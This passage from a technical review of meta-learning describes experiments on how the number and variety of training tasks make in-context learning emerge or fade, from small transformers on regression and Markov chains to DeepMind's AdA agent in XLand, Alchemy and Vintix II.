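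The result also does not carry over to smaller models. Llama 3 8B, from the same family, performed at about chance in the two-step game, so a study of that model would have found no learning to explain. The three-layer transformer learned its procedures by training only on an open grid or a tree, and a model trained on far more varied material may not need them.

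## Experiments that vary the number and variety of training tasks

Researchers test whether the number and variety of training tasks cause a learning procedure to appear by training the same kind of network many times and changing only the tasks. Nearly all these experiments use supervised prediction. The network reads some examples with their correct answers and predicts the next answer, so it takes no actions and collects no rewards. Like an RL² agent, it still has to adapt to each task with frozen weights.

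When the set of training tasks is finite, a network can do well either by storing every task in its weights and using the context only to identify the current one, or by working out each task from the context.

### From memorizing to learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. For each task, they drew one random matrix, multiplied every image's pixel values by it, and shuffled the labels, so 7s might be labeled 3 in one task and 9 in another. The transformer read a series of labeled images and then had to label a new one.

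As a control, they trained a plain network that received one image at a time, with no examples. It could only store tasks, and the number it could store grew in proportion to its size. But once the transformer and the set of training tasks were both large enough, the transformer could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including new ones. This change required at least $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ training tasks.

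Kirsch and colleagues measured how much the transformer learned from the examples in each sequence by comparing its accuracy at the end with that at the start. After training on few tasks, it performed well on them from the first image and did not improve with further examples. With more tasks, it improved over the sequence, but only on tasks from training. With thousands, it also improved on new tasks, including some built from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures not used in training.

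After 99 examples, the transformer trained on digits labelled the next image correctly 74 percent of the time on digit tasks and 62 percent on clothing. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, it was correct 19 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Ordinary gradient descent on the same examples reached 70, 51 and 15 percent respectively. An LSTM with the same training reached only 25 percent on digits, so training on many tasks was not enough by itself. Kirsch and colleagues think the limit is how much memory the model can use for a prediction, which is much larger in a transformer.

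### A case where both solutions are known

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks for which both solutions can be calculated exactly. Each task is a vector $w$ of eight numbers, and each example is a random input $x$ with the output $y = w^\top x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The network receives up to 16 examples. Before training, the researchers drew $M$ task vectors from a bell-shaped distribution, and every training sequence used one of them.

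The best predictor for the training tasks is a weighted average of the stored vectors, with more weight on those that fit the examples:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left( -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_j \left( y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j \right)^2 \right).$$

This is exact Bayesian inference for an agent that believes no other tasks exist. If $w$ could be any vector from the bell-shaped distribution, the best predictor would be *ridge regression*,

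$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = \left( X^\top X + \sigma^2 I \right)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ collect the inputs and outputs seen so far. Suppose each task were a single slope, the training slopes were 1 and 3, and a new task had slope 1.8. As examples accumulated, the memorizing formula would settle on 1, while ridge regression would settle on 1.8.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error stayed close to that of the memorizing formula. With more tasks, the network did much better than the formula on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues then kept $M$ fixed and gave the network more sequences per task. With $2^{14}$ tasks (16,384) or fewer, the extra data moved its predictions towards the memorizing formula, and with $2^{15}$ or more it moved them towards ridge regression.

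The memorizing formula always has the lowest error on the training tasks, so a network that behaves like ridge regression has not fully minimized its training error. Because they didn't, these networks could learn tasks that exact inference would have ruled out.

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar shift with rules that have no intermediate values to interpolate between. Each task was a rule $z = ax + by \bmod 29$, where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, for example, the inputs $x = 10$ and $y = 5$ give 35, which leaves a remainder of 6. There are 841 such rules, and a six-layer transformer could solve unseen ones after training on about 256. Its accuracy on the training rules fell as this ability appeared. The result depended on including all the training rules in equal numbers in every batch. When the researchers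 sampled batches at random instead, the network failed to learn any rule.

### Limited capacity or a race between circuits

A network may learn a general rule because it lacks the capacity to memorize every task. If so, a larger network should need more tasks before it stops memorizing, and Raventós and colleagues found that it did. Their small transformer stopped memorizing at about 2,900 tasks, while one with twice as many layers and twice the width did so only above 16,384. *Weight decay*, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, lowered the threshold. But a larger network may also memorize faster, so changing its size doesn't isolate the effect of capacity.

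Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, proposed that whether a network memorizes or generalizes depends on how quickly it learns to do each. Their network reads 100 random items, each with a label of $+1$ or $-1$, and then sees one of the items again without its label. It can copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. The network switched from recalling to copying when the training data contained about 10,000 items.

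In a simplified version of the network, an attention layer does the copying and a separate group of layers does the recalling. Let $\beta$ be how sharply attention picks out the matching item, and $w$ how strongly the copied label counts. Early in training, these change at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left( e^{\beta} - c_2 w \right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta},$$

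where $N$ is the number of items in the context and $c_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The important quantity is $c_1$, the average probability that the recalling layers still give to the wrong label. As they memorize, $c_1$ falls, and copying develops more slowly. If they finish first, $c_1$ reaches zero and copying never develops. More items take longer to memorize, which gives copying time to win.

This account predicts that small differences in the starting weights decide the outcome near the threshold. Consistent with this, Nguyen and Reddy found that their networks ended up either copying or recalling, with few in between. They leave open the possibility that capacity sometimes matters, and they derive a measure of which constraint applies to a given architecture.

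Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) ran a more direct test in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ *Markov chains*, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own table of probabilities. A network can predict the next state by counting which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain, or by recognizing the chain and using a stored copy of its table.

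Gibson and colleagues traced separate circuits for these strategies. In the recognizing network, one vector encodes the chain's identity. When they replaced this vector with one from a sequence generated by another chain, the network's predictions followed the other chain. This is strong evidence for claim (b), that the network follows an identifiable procedure, although here the procedure is recognizing known tasks.

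Counting first appeared at about 94 chains. Gibson and colleagues then slowed the development of the counting circuit by scaling down part of its gradient during training, and the threshold roughly doubled. The architecture was unchanged, so limited capacity alone can't explain the result. In another experiment, they sped up memorization by labeling each sequence with the chain it came from, and the threshold rose tenfold. This result is harder to interpret because the labels also reduce how much the network has to memorize.

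### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Neither limited capacity nor a race fully explains why a network that doesn't memorize should settle on the true general rule, when many other imperfect solutions exist. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, suggest that training behaves as if it weighed each solution's fit to the data against its complexity. They describe the network's output as a mixture,

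$$h = p\,M + (1-p)\,G,$$

where $M$ is the Bayesian predictor that assumes only the training tasks exist, and $G$ is the Bayesian predictor for the wider distribution they came from. $M$ fits the training data better, but it becomes more complex with every task it has to store, while $G$ stays the same. The weight $p$ therefore falls as the number of tasks rises. It grows with further training, because the evidence for the better fit accumulates.

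Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on regression, on a labelling task like Nguyen and Reddy's, and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn. They fitted three free parameters using some combinations of the number of tasks and training time. The formula then predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions they hadn't used for fitting.

The formula's success is impressive, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. The formula assumes a preference for simple solutions and compares only two candidates, both supplied by the researchers. A race in which simpler circuits form faster could produce the same pattern. The accounts also come from overlapping groups, since Gautam Reddy is an author of all three papers that propose or test the race and the trade-off. The two accounts are best seen as explanations at different levels, and the interventions on Markov chains give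 the firmest evidence about cause.

### In-context learning can fade

A network can learn to use its context and later stop doing so. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports this in a setting that earlier researchers had designed to encourage in-context learning. The earlier work had stopped training at 500,000 steps. When training continued well past that point, the ability to use new examples peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling and the network came to rely on its weights instead. This happened even when the context always contained the answer.

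In Nguyen and Reddy's account, copying slows memorization but doesn't stop it, because a little loss always remains. Once the network has memorized the items, the copying circuit is no longer needed, and weight decay gradually removes it. Their network lost the ability to copy only when they applied stronger decay to the attention layer than to the recalling layers, so this explanation may not cover every case.

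The network's capacity also matters. In the Markov chain experiments, networks trained on more than 94 chains learned to count, but many later switched to recognizing chains. The time before the switch grew roughly as $(K^* - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of training chains and $K^*$ is about 7,000. By that formula, counting would last 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. Above $K^*$, Gibson and colleagues expect counting to last indefinitely, because the network can't store the chains reliably. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated, although the share of chains that the networks memorized gave a consistent estimate.

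Wurgaft and colleagues' trade-off also predicts fading, because memorization's better fit eventually outweighs its complexity. They found that the time until the switch to memorization grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. In modular arithmetic, the six-layer transformer trained on 256 rules gained and then lost the ability to solve new ones, while a four-layer network kept much of that ability.

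*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the contrast mathematically. With few training prompts, the error on new prompts rises during training while the training error approaches zero. With many, the error on new prompts falls steadily. The paper puts the boundary between the two cases roughly where the error on new prompts is six times the training error, a convention rather than a sharp threshold. So a frozen-weights test on new tasks can give different results at different points in the same training run.

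### Number and spread

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the number of training tasks separately from how much the tasks differed. They again used regression, but each task vector had ten numbers and a length of 1, so the tasks lay on the surface of a sphere. They drew training tasks from a cap around one pole and changed the spread of the tasks by varying the angle from the pole to the cap's edge. At 180 degrees, the cap covers the whole sphere.

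With narrow caps, the transformers learned new tasks inside the cap but failed outside it. Once the cap reached about 120 degrees, they did equally well everywhere. With noise in the data, this happened at about 135 degrees. For tasks outside the cap, an exact Bayesian predictor for the cap could at best choose the nearest task inside it, and the transformers outperformed that predictor near the opposite pole.

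The training range was wider than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120-degree cap covers about 94 percent of the sphere and a 135-degree cap about 99 percent. The networks did generalize to tasks more than 50 degrees from any in training, but only after training on a range that covered nearly all of the sphere's surface.

Specializing helped when examples were scarce. Networks trained on caps up to about 90 degrees made better predictions inside their cap than *ordinary least squares*, the standard method for fitting a line, because their training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. Wang and colleagues' bandit agents had benefited similarly from training on related arms.

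Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks, varying the angle of the cap and the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. With too few tasks, a network failed even on new tasks from inside its cap. With enough tasks from a narrow cap, it learned new tasks only from that cap. It learned new tasks from across the whole sphere only when its training tasks were both numerous and widely spread. How many were needed depended on the spread, so the number of tasks alone is not enough to predict which new tasks a network can learn.

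### Varied tasks that leave little to infer

Even widely spread tasks may not require an agent to work out which one it is in. Robotics researchers often vary hidden physical conditions, such as masses and forces, during training. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measured how much an agent would gain from knowing these conditions. Their measure, *predictive headroom*, is

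$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta, s, a} \left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( T_\theta(\cdot \mid s, a) \,\|\, \bar{T}(\cdot \mid s, a) \right) \right],$$

where $T_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the next state under the hidden condition $\theta$, and $\bar{T}$ is the best prediction from the current state and action alone. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are.

Suppose a wind moves an agent one cell left or right at every step, with each direction equally likely. If the agent's position gives no clue about the wind's direction, the headroom is 0.69. If the agent is so far left that a leftward wind is 95 percent certain, the headroom drops to 0.20. The wind is just as strong, but the position already reveals most of what an agent with memory could infer.

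Smirnov and colleagues measured this effect in two grid environments and one with continuous movement. *Wind* pushes the agent in a hidden direction, *Resistance* makes its actions fail at a hidden rate, and *Attractor* pulls it towards a hidden corner. The table compares the effect of the hidden condition at a fixed set of states, at the states the agent visited, and after taking into account what those states reveal:

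| Environment | Fixed states | Visited states | Remaining headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The hidden condition never made much difference in Resistance. It mattered a lot in the other environments, but the agent's position or speed revealed most of it. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent to a random position and direction every ten steps, the headroom in Wind rose from 0.078 to 0.411. The resets also changed which states the agent visited, so not all of the increase comes from removing that information.

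The researchers used random actions, looked only one step ahead and trained no policies. A trained agent would visit different states and might need to know the wind to plan a longer route. Still, adding more winds to such an environment could make the tasks more varied while giving the agent little reason to learn from its history.

### World models

Experiments on *world models*, networks that predict what an agent will observe after an action, are closer to reinforcement learning but still train on prediction. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, distinguished environment recognition, which uses stored models of the training environments, from environment learning, which builds predictions from the context. For a context of $T$ steps, they derived upper limits on the error of each in an unseen environment:

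$$\text{recognition: } \min\left[ \frac{c\,(|\mathcal{E}|-1)}{\sqrt{T}},\, d \right] + m, \qquad \text{learning: } \sqrt{\frac{2\,|O||S||A| \log(4|O|/\delta)}{T}} .$$

Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of training environments, $d$ is the largest difference between any two of them, and $m$ is the error of the stored model that best matches the new environment. There are $|O|$ possible observations, $|S|$ possible states and $|A|$ possible actions, $\delta$ is the chance that the second limit fails, and $c$ is a constant. A longer context can reduce the limit for learning towards zero but can't remove $m$.

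The limit for recognition rises with the number of training environments, and the limit for learning rises with their complexity. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that many simple environments should favour learning, while very long training should favour recognition as the stored models become accurate. They report that experiments on generated mazes and on simulated cart-poles with varied physical properties agreed with the theory.

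The mathematical argument is weaker evidence than those experiments, because an upper limit on error can be far above the actual error. The limit for learning also applies only to very long contexts. In a fully visible five-by-five grid with four actions, the context would need to be about 360,000 steps long for the limit to hold with 95 percent probability. The theory gives a plausible direction for each effect, but it can't predict how many environments a practical agent would need.

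### Reinforcement learning, and what carries over to agents

In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained reinforcement learning agents in a grid world where the agent makes a goal object by combining and transforming other objects in the right order. They separately varied the training tasks' maps, objects and recipe structures. After training on one set of tasks, the agents moved to a new set and kept learning.

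More variety of any kind reduced the drop in success at the switch. In a second environment, where the agent moves objects by bumping into them, going from 1 to 1,000 tasks also reduced the drop in success rate, from about 0.95 to 0.5. Over a sequence of ten task sets, however, high variety made it harder to adapt. The agents plateaued on new tasks but kept improving at old ones without practising them.

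Seth and colleagues let the weights change throughout, so they did not test whether an agent could learn with frozen weights. Success just after the switch shows how well existing skills transfer, but not that an agent improves within a trial. The rules for combining objects also stayed the same in every task, so an agent could store them in its weights. Greater variety might therefore improve general skills without producing an inner loop.

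*Meta Reinforcement Learning for Fast Spectrum Sharing in Vehicular Networks* (2023) compared agents trained on 72, 243 and 432 tasks in sharing radio channels between vehicles. Those trained on 432 tasks performed best at first in a new environment, and their performance settled in about 45 episodes. The comparison doesn't isolate the number of tasks, because the amount of outer-loop training also differed between the groups. The agents adapted by changing their weights from a learned starting point. Lange and Sprekeler's bandit experiments did test learning within a trial, but they varied the spread of payouts, not the number of training tasks.

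The thresholds from prediction experiments are a poor guide to how many tasks an agent needs:

| Experiment | What counts as one task | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues | A Markov chain | 94 |
| He and colleagues | An arithmetic rule | 256 |
| Kirsch and colleagues | A scrambling of images and labels | 8,192 |
| Nguyen and Reddy | An item with its label | 10,000 |
| Raventós and colleagues | A regression vector | 16,384 to 32,768 |

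These numbers depend on the network, how it was trained, and what the researchers counted as a task. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned to find unseen goals after training on only 80 goals, but those goals were all on a small grid and had much in common with the unseen ones.

The competition between memorizing and learning is more likely to carry over, especially to agents such as the Decision-Pretrained Transformer that train by predicting recorded actions. It could also arise in agents trained on reward, because an inner loop can add little reward if the policy already does well on every training task. But those agents collect their own data, and exploring increases their reward only once they can use what they find. This could slow the development of the inner loop and raise the number of tasks required, though none of these experiments measured that.

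Agents should be least likely to memorize tasks when they train on a newly drawn task in every trial, as in Duan and colleagues' bandit experiments, and most likely when they train for a long time on a fixed collection. A direct test would train agents on reward with different numbers of tasks, while keeping the spread of tasks and the need for inference constant. At several points in training, it would freeze the weights and measure how much the agents improve on unseen tasks. Researchers have carried out part of this test in generated 3D worlds, with far larger collections of tasks.

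## Large agents trained in generated worlds

DeepMind tested whether the same kind of training works on tasks that are closer to everyday physical problems than bandits and small grids are. It used XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscapes, objects and goals.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, where a goal is a condition, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, and the agent earns 1 for every step on which the condition is true. Training on a fixed distribution of tasks didn't succeed, so the training program kept changing the tasks as the agents improved. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that people could solve, and it played versions of hide and seek and capture the flag far outside its training. It received its goal as an input, but not its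 reward. The project focused mainly on playing a new game well straight away, and improving over repeated attempts was the next step.

### Tasks with hidden rules

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) in a second version of XLand. They added *production rules*, each of which specifies a condition and the new objects that appear when it is met. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears.

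To make a task for one player, the program first picks a goal. It then adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger to produce the objects in the goal. It places the starting objects in a landscape with up to ten distractors, and adds dead-end rules that can use up something the agent needs. Finally, it hides some of the rules. It may hide a whole rule, one kind of object wherever it appears in the rules, or the relation that triggers a rule. Hiding these gives the agent something to find out, which varied tasks don't always do.

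The system allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks. Bauer and colleagues generated a pool of 25 billion by pairing 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 sets of goals and rules.

### How AdA was trained

AdA uses the same basic method as RL². It gets one to six attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory when the world resets after each attempt. (Bauer and colleagues call each attempt a "trial" and the whole series an "episode"; this report uses the two words the other way round.) At each step, the network receives a camera image, the goal, the visible parts of the rules, its last action and reward, and the time and number of attempts left.

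The memory is a transformer with six attention layers, each keeping its inputs from the previous 300 steps. Those inputs already contain information from earlier steps, so the six layers can in principle use information from up to 1,800 steps back, the length of six attempts at the maximum of 300 steps each. A plain recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt in this world, but adding attention to it recovered most of the transformer's performance.

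Most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so a curriculum selects which ones to use. In the more successful of two versions, the program trains AdA only on an archive of 1,000 tasks and keeps testing new candidates. A candidate replaces the lowest-scoring task in the archive if its own score is higher. A task's score is the average size of the agent's TD error over the steps of the last attempt, adjusted so that trials with different numbers of attempts are comparable. Large errors in the last attempt suggest that the agent still has something to learn about the task, whereas errors in early attempts may only mean that it is exploring. Over time, the selected tasks became more complex without anyone specifying the order.

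The other version of the curriculum compares AdA with a policy that does nothing, and keeps tasks where the two perform differently and AdA hasn't yet mastered the goal. Both versions did much better than drawing tasks at random. They also complicate the Bayesian theory, which assumes a fixed task distribution. Because the curriculum keeps changing the distribution, it is unclear what starting belief a perfectly trained AdA would have.

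The last ingredient is *distillation*, in which a large network starts by copying a smaller one. Bauer and colleagues first trained a teacher with 23 million transformer parameters from scratch. For the first 4 billion steps of AdA's training, an extra loss pulled AdA's action probabilities towards the teacher's, given the same history. The single-player AdA had 169 million transformer parameters, or 353 million parameters in total, and trained for 100 billion steps. Training both the teacher and AdA took about five weeks on 64 Google TPU chips.

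### One task from first attempt to last

In a held-out task called "Wrong Pair Disappears", AdA has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube, and a second hidden rule destroys the objects needed to make it. The landscape has drops that the agent can't climb back up, and much of it is out of sight from any one place.

AdA isn't told which objects belong together, so on the first attempt it tries different combinations until it finds either the solution or the dead end. A dead end ruins that attempt but helps with later ones, because the objects return and AdA can remember what happened. Once it has made the cube, it gathers the right objects more directly on later attempts. By the eighth, it does almost as well as a copy whose weights Bauer and colleagues fine-tuned on the hand-made test tasks.

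Bauer and colleagues call this hypothesis-driven exploration. The behaviour is also consistent with AdA simply avoiding the combination that failed and repeating the one that worked.

### First attempts and later improvement

Another test task distinguishes learning from good first attempts. Three spheres lie in different directions, and just one of them creates the goal object when picked up. The agent has time to reach only one sphere per attempt, so no policy can succeed more than a third of the time at first. Whatever an agent learned in training, it can improve only by remembering its earlier attempts. If it does, it can succeed two thirds of the time on the second attempt and every time on the third.

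On more than 80 percent of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, AdA did better on its last attempt when it was given more attempts. Its first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained only on single attempts. Because AdA's weights were frozen, this improvement is strong evidence for claim (a), and it covers a much wider range of tasks than earlier experiments did.

One result counts against calling AdA Bayes-adaptive. In the bandit with the known arm, the optimal agent explores when it has pulls left to use what it learns. AdA is given the number of attempts remaining, yet its first-attempt scores were almost identical whether it had one attempt or eight. Exploring more may not have helped on these tasks, but Bauer and colleagues also suspect the training. It discounted later rewards and counted reward from every attempt, so AdA had little incentive to sacrifice an early attempt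 for information.

AdA could also learn from experience it hadn't generated. When a fine-tuned agent controlled AdA's body for the first attempt, AdA usually did better on later attempts than it would have alone, although it had never trained on demonstrations. This worked for short routes and for solutions with one or two rules. When a solution had three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring.

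### The comparison with people

Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-designed tasks, after 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how rules work. Because players would remember a task they had already seen, each player saw each task only once, with 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 attempts. On the median task, both the players and AdA improved with more attempts, and AdA improved at least as steeply.

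So AdA adapts about as fast as people do in this world, but it had already practiced there for 100 billion steps, while the players had 23 tasks and some of them reported lag. Bauer and colleagues also used scores on the hand-designed tasks to choose the training settings for their best agent, so those tasks weren't entirely independent of AdA's design, even though AdA never trained on them.

In one exception, people could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to push two others together, but AdA couldn't, even after watching an expert human do it. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. In another, AdA solved a task requiring delicate object handling that human players failed even when they could see all the rules.

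### Model size, memory and the task pool

When Bauer and colleagues trained agents for the same number of steps, scores rose steadily as the transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and the gain was larger when the agent had more attempts. When they instead fixed the total computation, performance peaked at about 57 million transformer parameters, though they think inefficient code for choosing actions made the larger models look worse than they should.

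Extending the memory from 600 to 4,200 steps also helped. Five attempts take at most 1,500 steps, yet scores on five attempts kept rising as the memory grew beyond 1,800 steps. This is probably because looking up a stored step directly is easier for the network than recovering it from what later steps passed on.

The experiment most relevant to the link between breadth and learning compared training on a pool of 200 million tasks with training on the pool of 25 billion. Agents trained on the larger pool did better on new tasks, with the greatest difference on the tasks they found hardest. The difference was also bigger for a transformer with 75 million parameters than for one with 23 million. Bauer and colleagues suggest that larger models are more prone to overfitting a small pool.

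But no agent in this comparison could have worked through even the smaller pool. Training lasted 25 billion steps, and the program ran every accepted task at least 30 times for at least 75 steps each, so each agent trained on fewer than 12 million tasks. The agents therefore can't have suffered from repeating whole tasks too often. They did repeat parts of tasks, because the smaller pool combined only 4,000 landscapes with 50,000 sets of goals and rules, and each landscape could come up thousands of times. The larger pool probably helped because its parts were more varied, and counting every combination as a separate task exaggerates the variety.

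The experiment also can't show how many training tasks an agent needs before it learns to adapt. Both pools contained far more tasks than the thresholds measured in small prediction models, and agents trained on either pool adapted. Finding a threshold would have required smaller pools, with hundreds or thousands of tasks.

Some changes helped only in combination with others:

| Change | Without the other ingredient | With it |
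|---|---|---|
| Transformer of 265 million parameters instead of 23 million | Worse when trained from scratch | Clearly better after distillation from a small teacher |
| Same number of memory entries spread over four times as many steps | No gain when training allowed up to 6 attempts | Further gains when training allowed up to 24 |
| Transformer larger than 42 million parameters | Worse when every task took place in one empty room | Better when landscapes varied |

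Training with up to 24 attempts helped even without the longer memory. With both, AdA kept adapting for more than 30 minutes, whereas agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after 13 attempts. The empty-room result is less certain than the others because the two groups of agents had different teachers and were given different tests.

### Alchemy, where many tasks were not enough

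Two years before AdA, another DeepMind team found that an agent could train on a huge number of related tasks and still fail to learn what they had in common. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built *Alchemy*, a game in which the player dips stones into potions to make the stones more valuable. A stone is worth $-3$, $-1$, 1 or 15 points, and potions change its size, colour or shape. Each set of potion effects and stone values, called a chemistry, stays fixed for ten rounds, then changes. There are 167,424 possible chemistries.

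Some principles never change. Potions come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, for instance, so a player who sees red make a stone larger knows that green will make one smaller. Wang, King and colleagues built an *ideal observer* that knows these principles, keeps an exact belief about the chemistry and searches for the best actions in the current round. They compared it with a crude strategy that dips a stone into random potions until it is worth 15. These are the average scores over ten rounds:

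| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Random potions | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, an agent with an LSTM memory | 140.2 |
| V-MPO, an agent with a transformer memory | 156.2 |
| V-MPO, version of the game without graphics | 155.4 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |

V-MPO closed only about 8 percent of the gap between choosing potions at random and the ideal observer. In the version without graphics, the agent received a plain list of the stones and potions and chose a combination directly, so neither vision nor movement explains the failure. It also played a billion ten-round games in that version, an average of about 6,000 per chemistry, so a lack of practice doesn't explain it either.

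The agent also gathered enough information. By dipping stones almost at random, it revealed most of the chemistry in the first round, but it used as many potions in the last round as in the first. A model that ignored the opposite pairs fitted its choices better than one that used them. The agent had collected the information without learning to use it, which differs from the trap described in earlier work, where an agent can't learn to use information it never collects.

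Wang, King and colleagues then gave the agent more help until it succeeded. In a version of the task without graphics, giving it the true chemistry brought its score close to the ideal observer's, and giving it the ideal observer's belief state helped nearly as much. The agent could therefore act well once it knew the chemistry, but it had failed to infer the chemistry on its own.

The most informative change was to have the agent also predict, during training, the current chemistry and how many stones and potions of each kind were present. It got no extra information during testing, yet in the game without graphics its score approached the ideal observer's. Predicting the counts helped more than predicting the chemistry, even though the counts were already implicit in the agent's input. The network was evidently capable of the inference but hadn't learned to make it from reward alone, much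 as RL² had failed to find a strategy for large bandits that it could learn by copying.

Alchemy inspired AdA's production rules, but two features of AdA's training may explain why it adapted. XLand contains many single-rule tasks, which the curriculum could use as easier first steps, and AdA also had distillation. Either could have helped the outer loop make the initial progress it lacked in Alchemy. The results are hard to compare, however, because Bauer and colleagues had no ideal observer for XLand, as there is for Alchemy, and measured AdA against a fine-tuned copy of itself. AdA clearly uses what it learns from earlier attempts, but how much of the available information it uses is unknown.

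*A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports significant improvements on the version of Alchemy without graphics, using an agent that plans with a model during play. The researchers built the planning into the agent, so the result is not evidence that training on many tasks would produce planning.

### Large agents since AdA

Researchers have since built open counterparts to parts of this work. XLand-MiniGrid offers related tasks in a fast grid world, and *XLand-100B* (2024) is a large dataset for in-context reinforcement learning. The large agents of 2025 and 2026 have mostly learned from recorded data like this, rather than from reward as AdA did.

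One of them, OmniRL, is a transformer trained on histories that several kinds of policy produced in a vast number of randomly generated decision processes. *ICR-RL* (2025) calls it effective but notes that it handles only discrete states and actions. ICR-RL's own method solves the prediction problems within reinforcement learning using a general-purpose regression model that was not trained on decision processes, so people designed its reinforcement learning algorithm instead of having a model learn one from varied tasks.

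The first *Vintix* model applied Algorithm Distillation to several kinds of control problem at once, but did poorly on new tasks. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) switched to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer in *Vintix II*. Their model has 928 million parameters and trained on 710 million steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, driving and the heating of buildings. They held out 46 tasks for testing.

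Vintix II needed a new output stage for continuous actions, because a network that predicts a single bell curve may steer straight ahead when half of the plausible tasks require steering left and half require steering right. The new stage starts from random noise $x_0$ and moves it step by step towards an action. In training, the network is given a point $x_u = (1-u)\,x_0 + u\,a^*$ part of the way between the noise and the expert's action $a^*$, and learns to predict the direction $a^* - x_0$. Different starting noise can then lead to steering left or right, so posterior sampling remains possible.

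Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and the demonstrator is 100. With 2,500 steps of expert play in its context, the model scored between 78 and 102 on new tasks in four domains. It did about as well with an empty context in eight of the ten domains, but clearly worse on new robot-arm and robot-hand tasks. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that exploration is still a weakness of such models.

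A high score from an empty context may not be evidence of learning, though. On the training tasks in four domains, the model was close to the demonstrator from its first episode. On new tasks in seven domains, raising the amount of expert play from 500 to 4,000 steps made little difference. Either a few examples were enough, or the weights already held most of what the tasks required. Polubarov and colleagues found that the model's actions became less varied as its context grew, which they see as consistent with posterior sampling. But any agent that grows more certain would show the same pattern, so this is a much weaker test than the ones smaller versions of this transformer failed.

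### What AdA's behaviour can't settle

Bauer and colleagues describe AdA as having a general in-context learning algorithm, but their evidence comes entirely from its behaviour. Its memory might hold a list of combinations it has tried, a belief about the hidden rules, or a record of which familiar kind of task this one resembles. Any of these could produce rising scores, so claim (b) remains open. Researchers could try to decode the hidden rules from AdA's activations after a failed attempt, or block its attention to that failure and see whether it repeats the mistake.

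Claim (c) is open for the same reason. AdA's training did include a small network that predicts rewards, values and the agent's action probabilities up to four steps ahead. Four steps last about half a second, far too short to simulate a chain of rules directly, and training used the predictions to improve the policy, not to search through plans during play. If AdA does search through possible combinations, it must have learned to do so elsewhere in the network. Hoppmann and Scholz, who survey the research that led to AdA, warn that without precise definitions and measures it is hard to tell how far the abilities of such large agents amount to genuine meta-learning.

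## Language-model agents trained across many environments

AdA learned to adapt from scratch. A language model can already adapt to some extent before it is trained to act, and text prediction alone gave Llama 3 70B internal signals that resemble temporal-difference errors. Any measurement of what training on many environments adds to a language-model agent therefore has to compare the agent with the same model before that training.

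A language model acts as an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The program describes the current situation in text, the model writes its reasoning followed by an action, and the program carries out the action and describes the result. The text so far serves as the agent's memory.

### What models did without the training

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on multi-armed bandits. The models did not explore reliably without a great deal of help from researchers, according to *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Newer models have since replaced them, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

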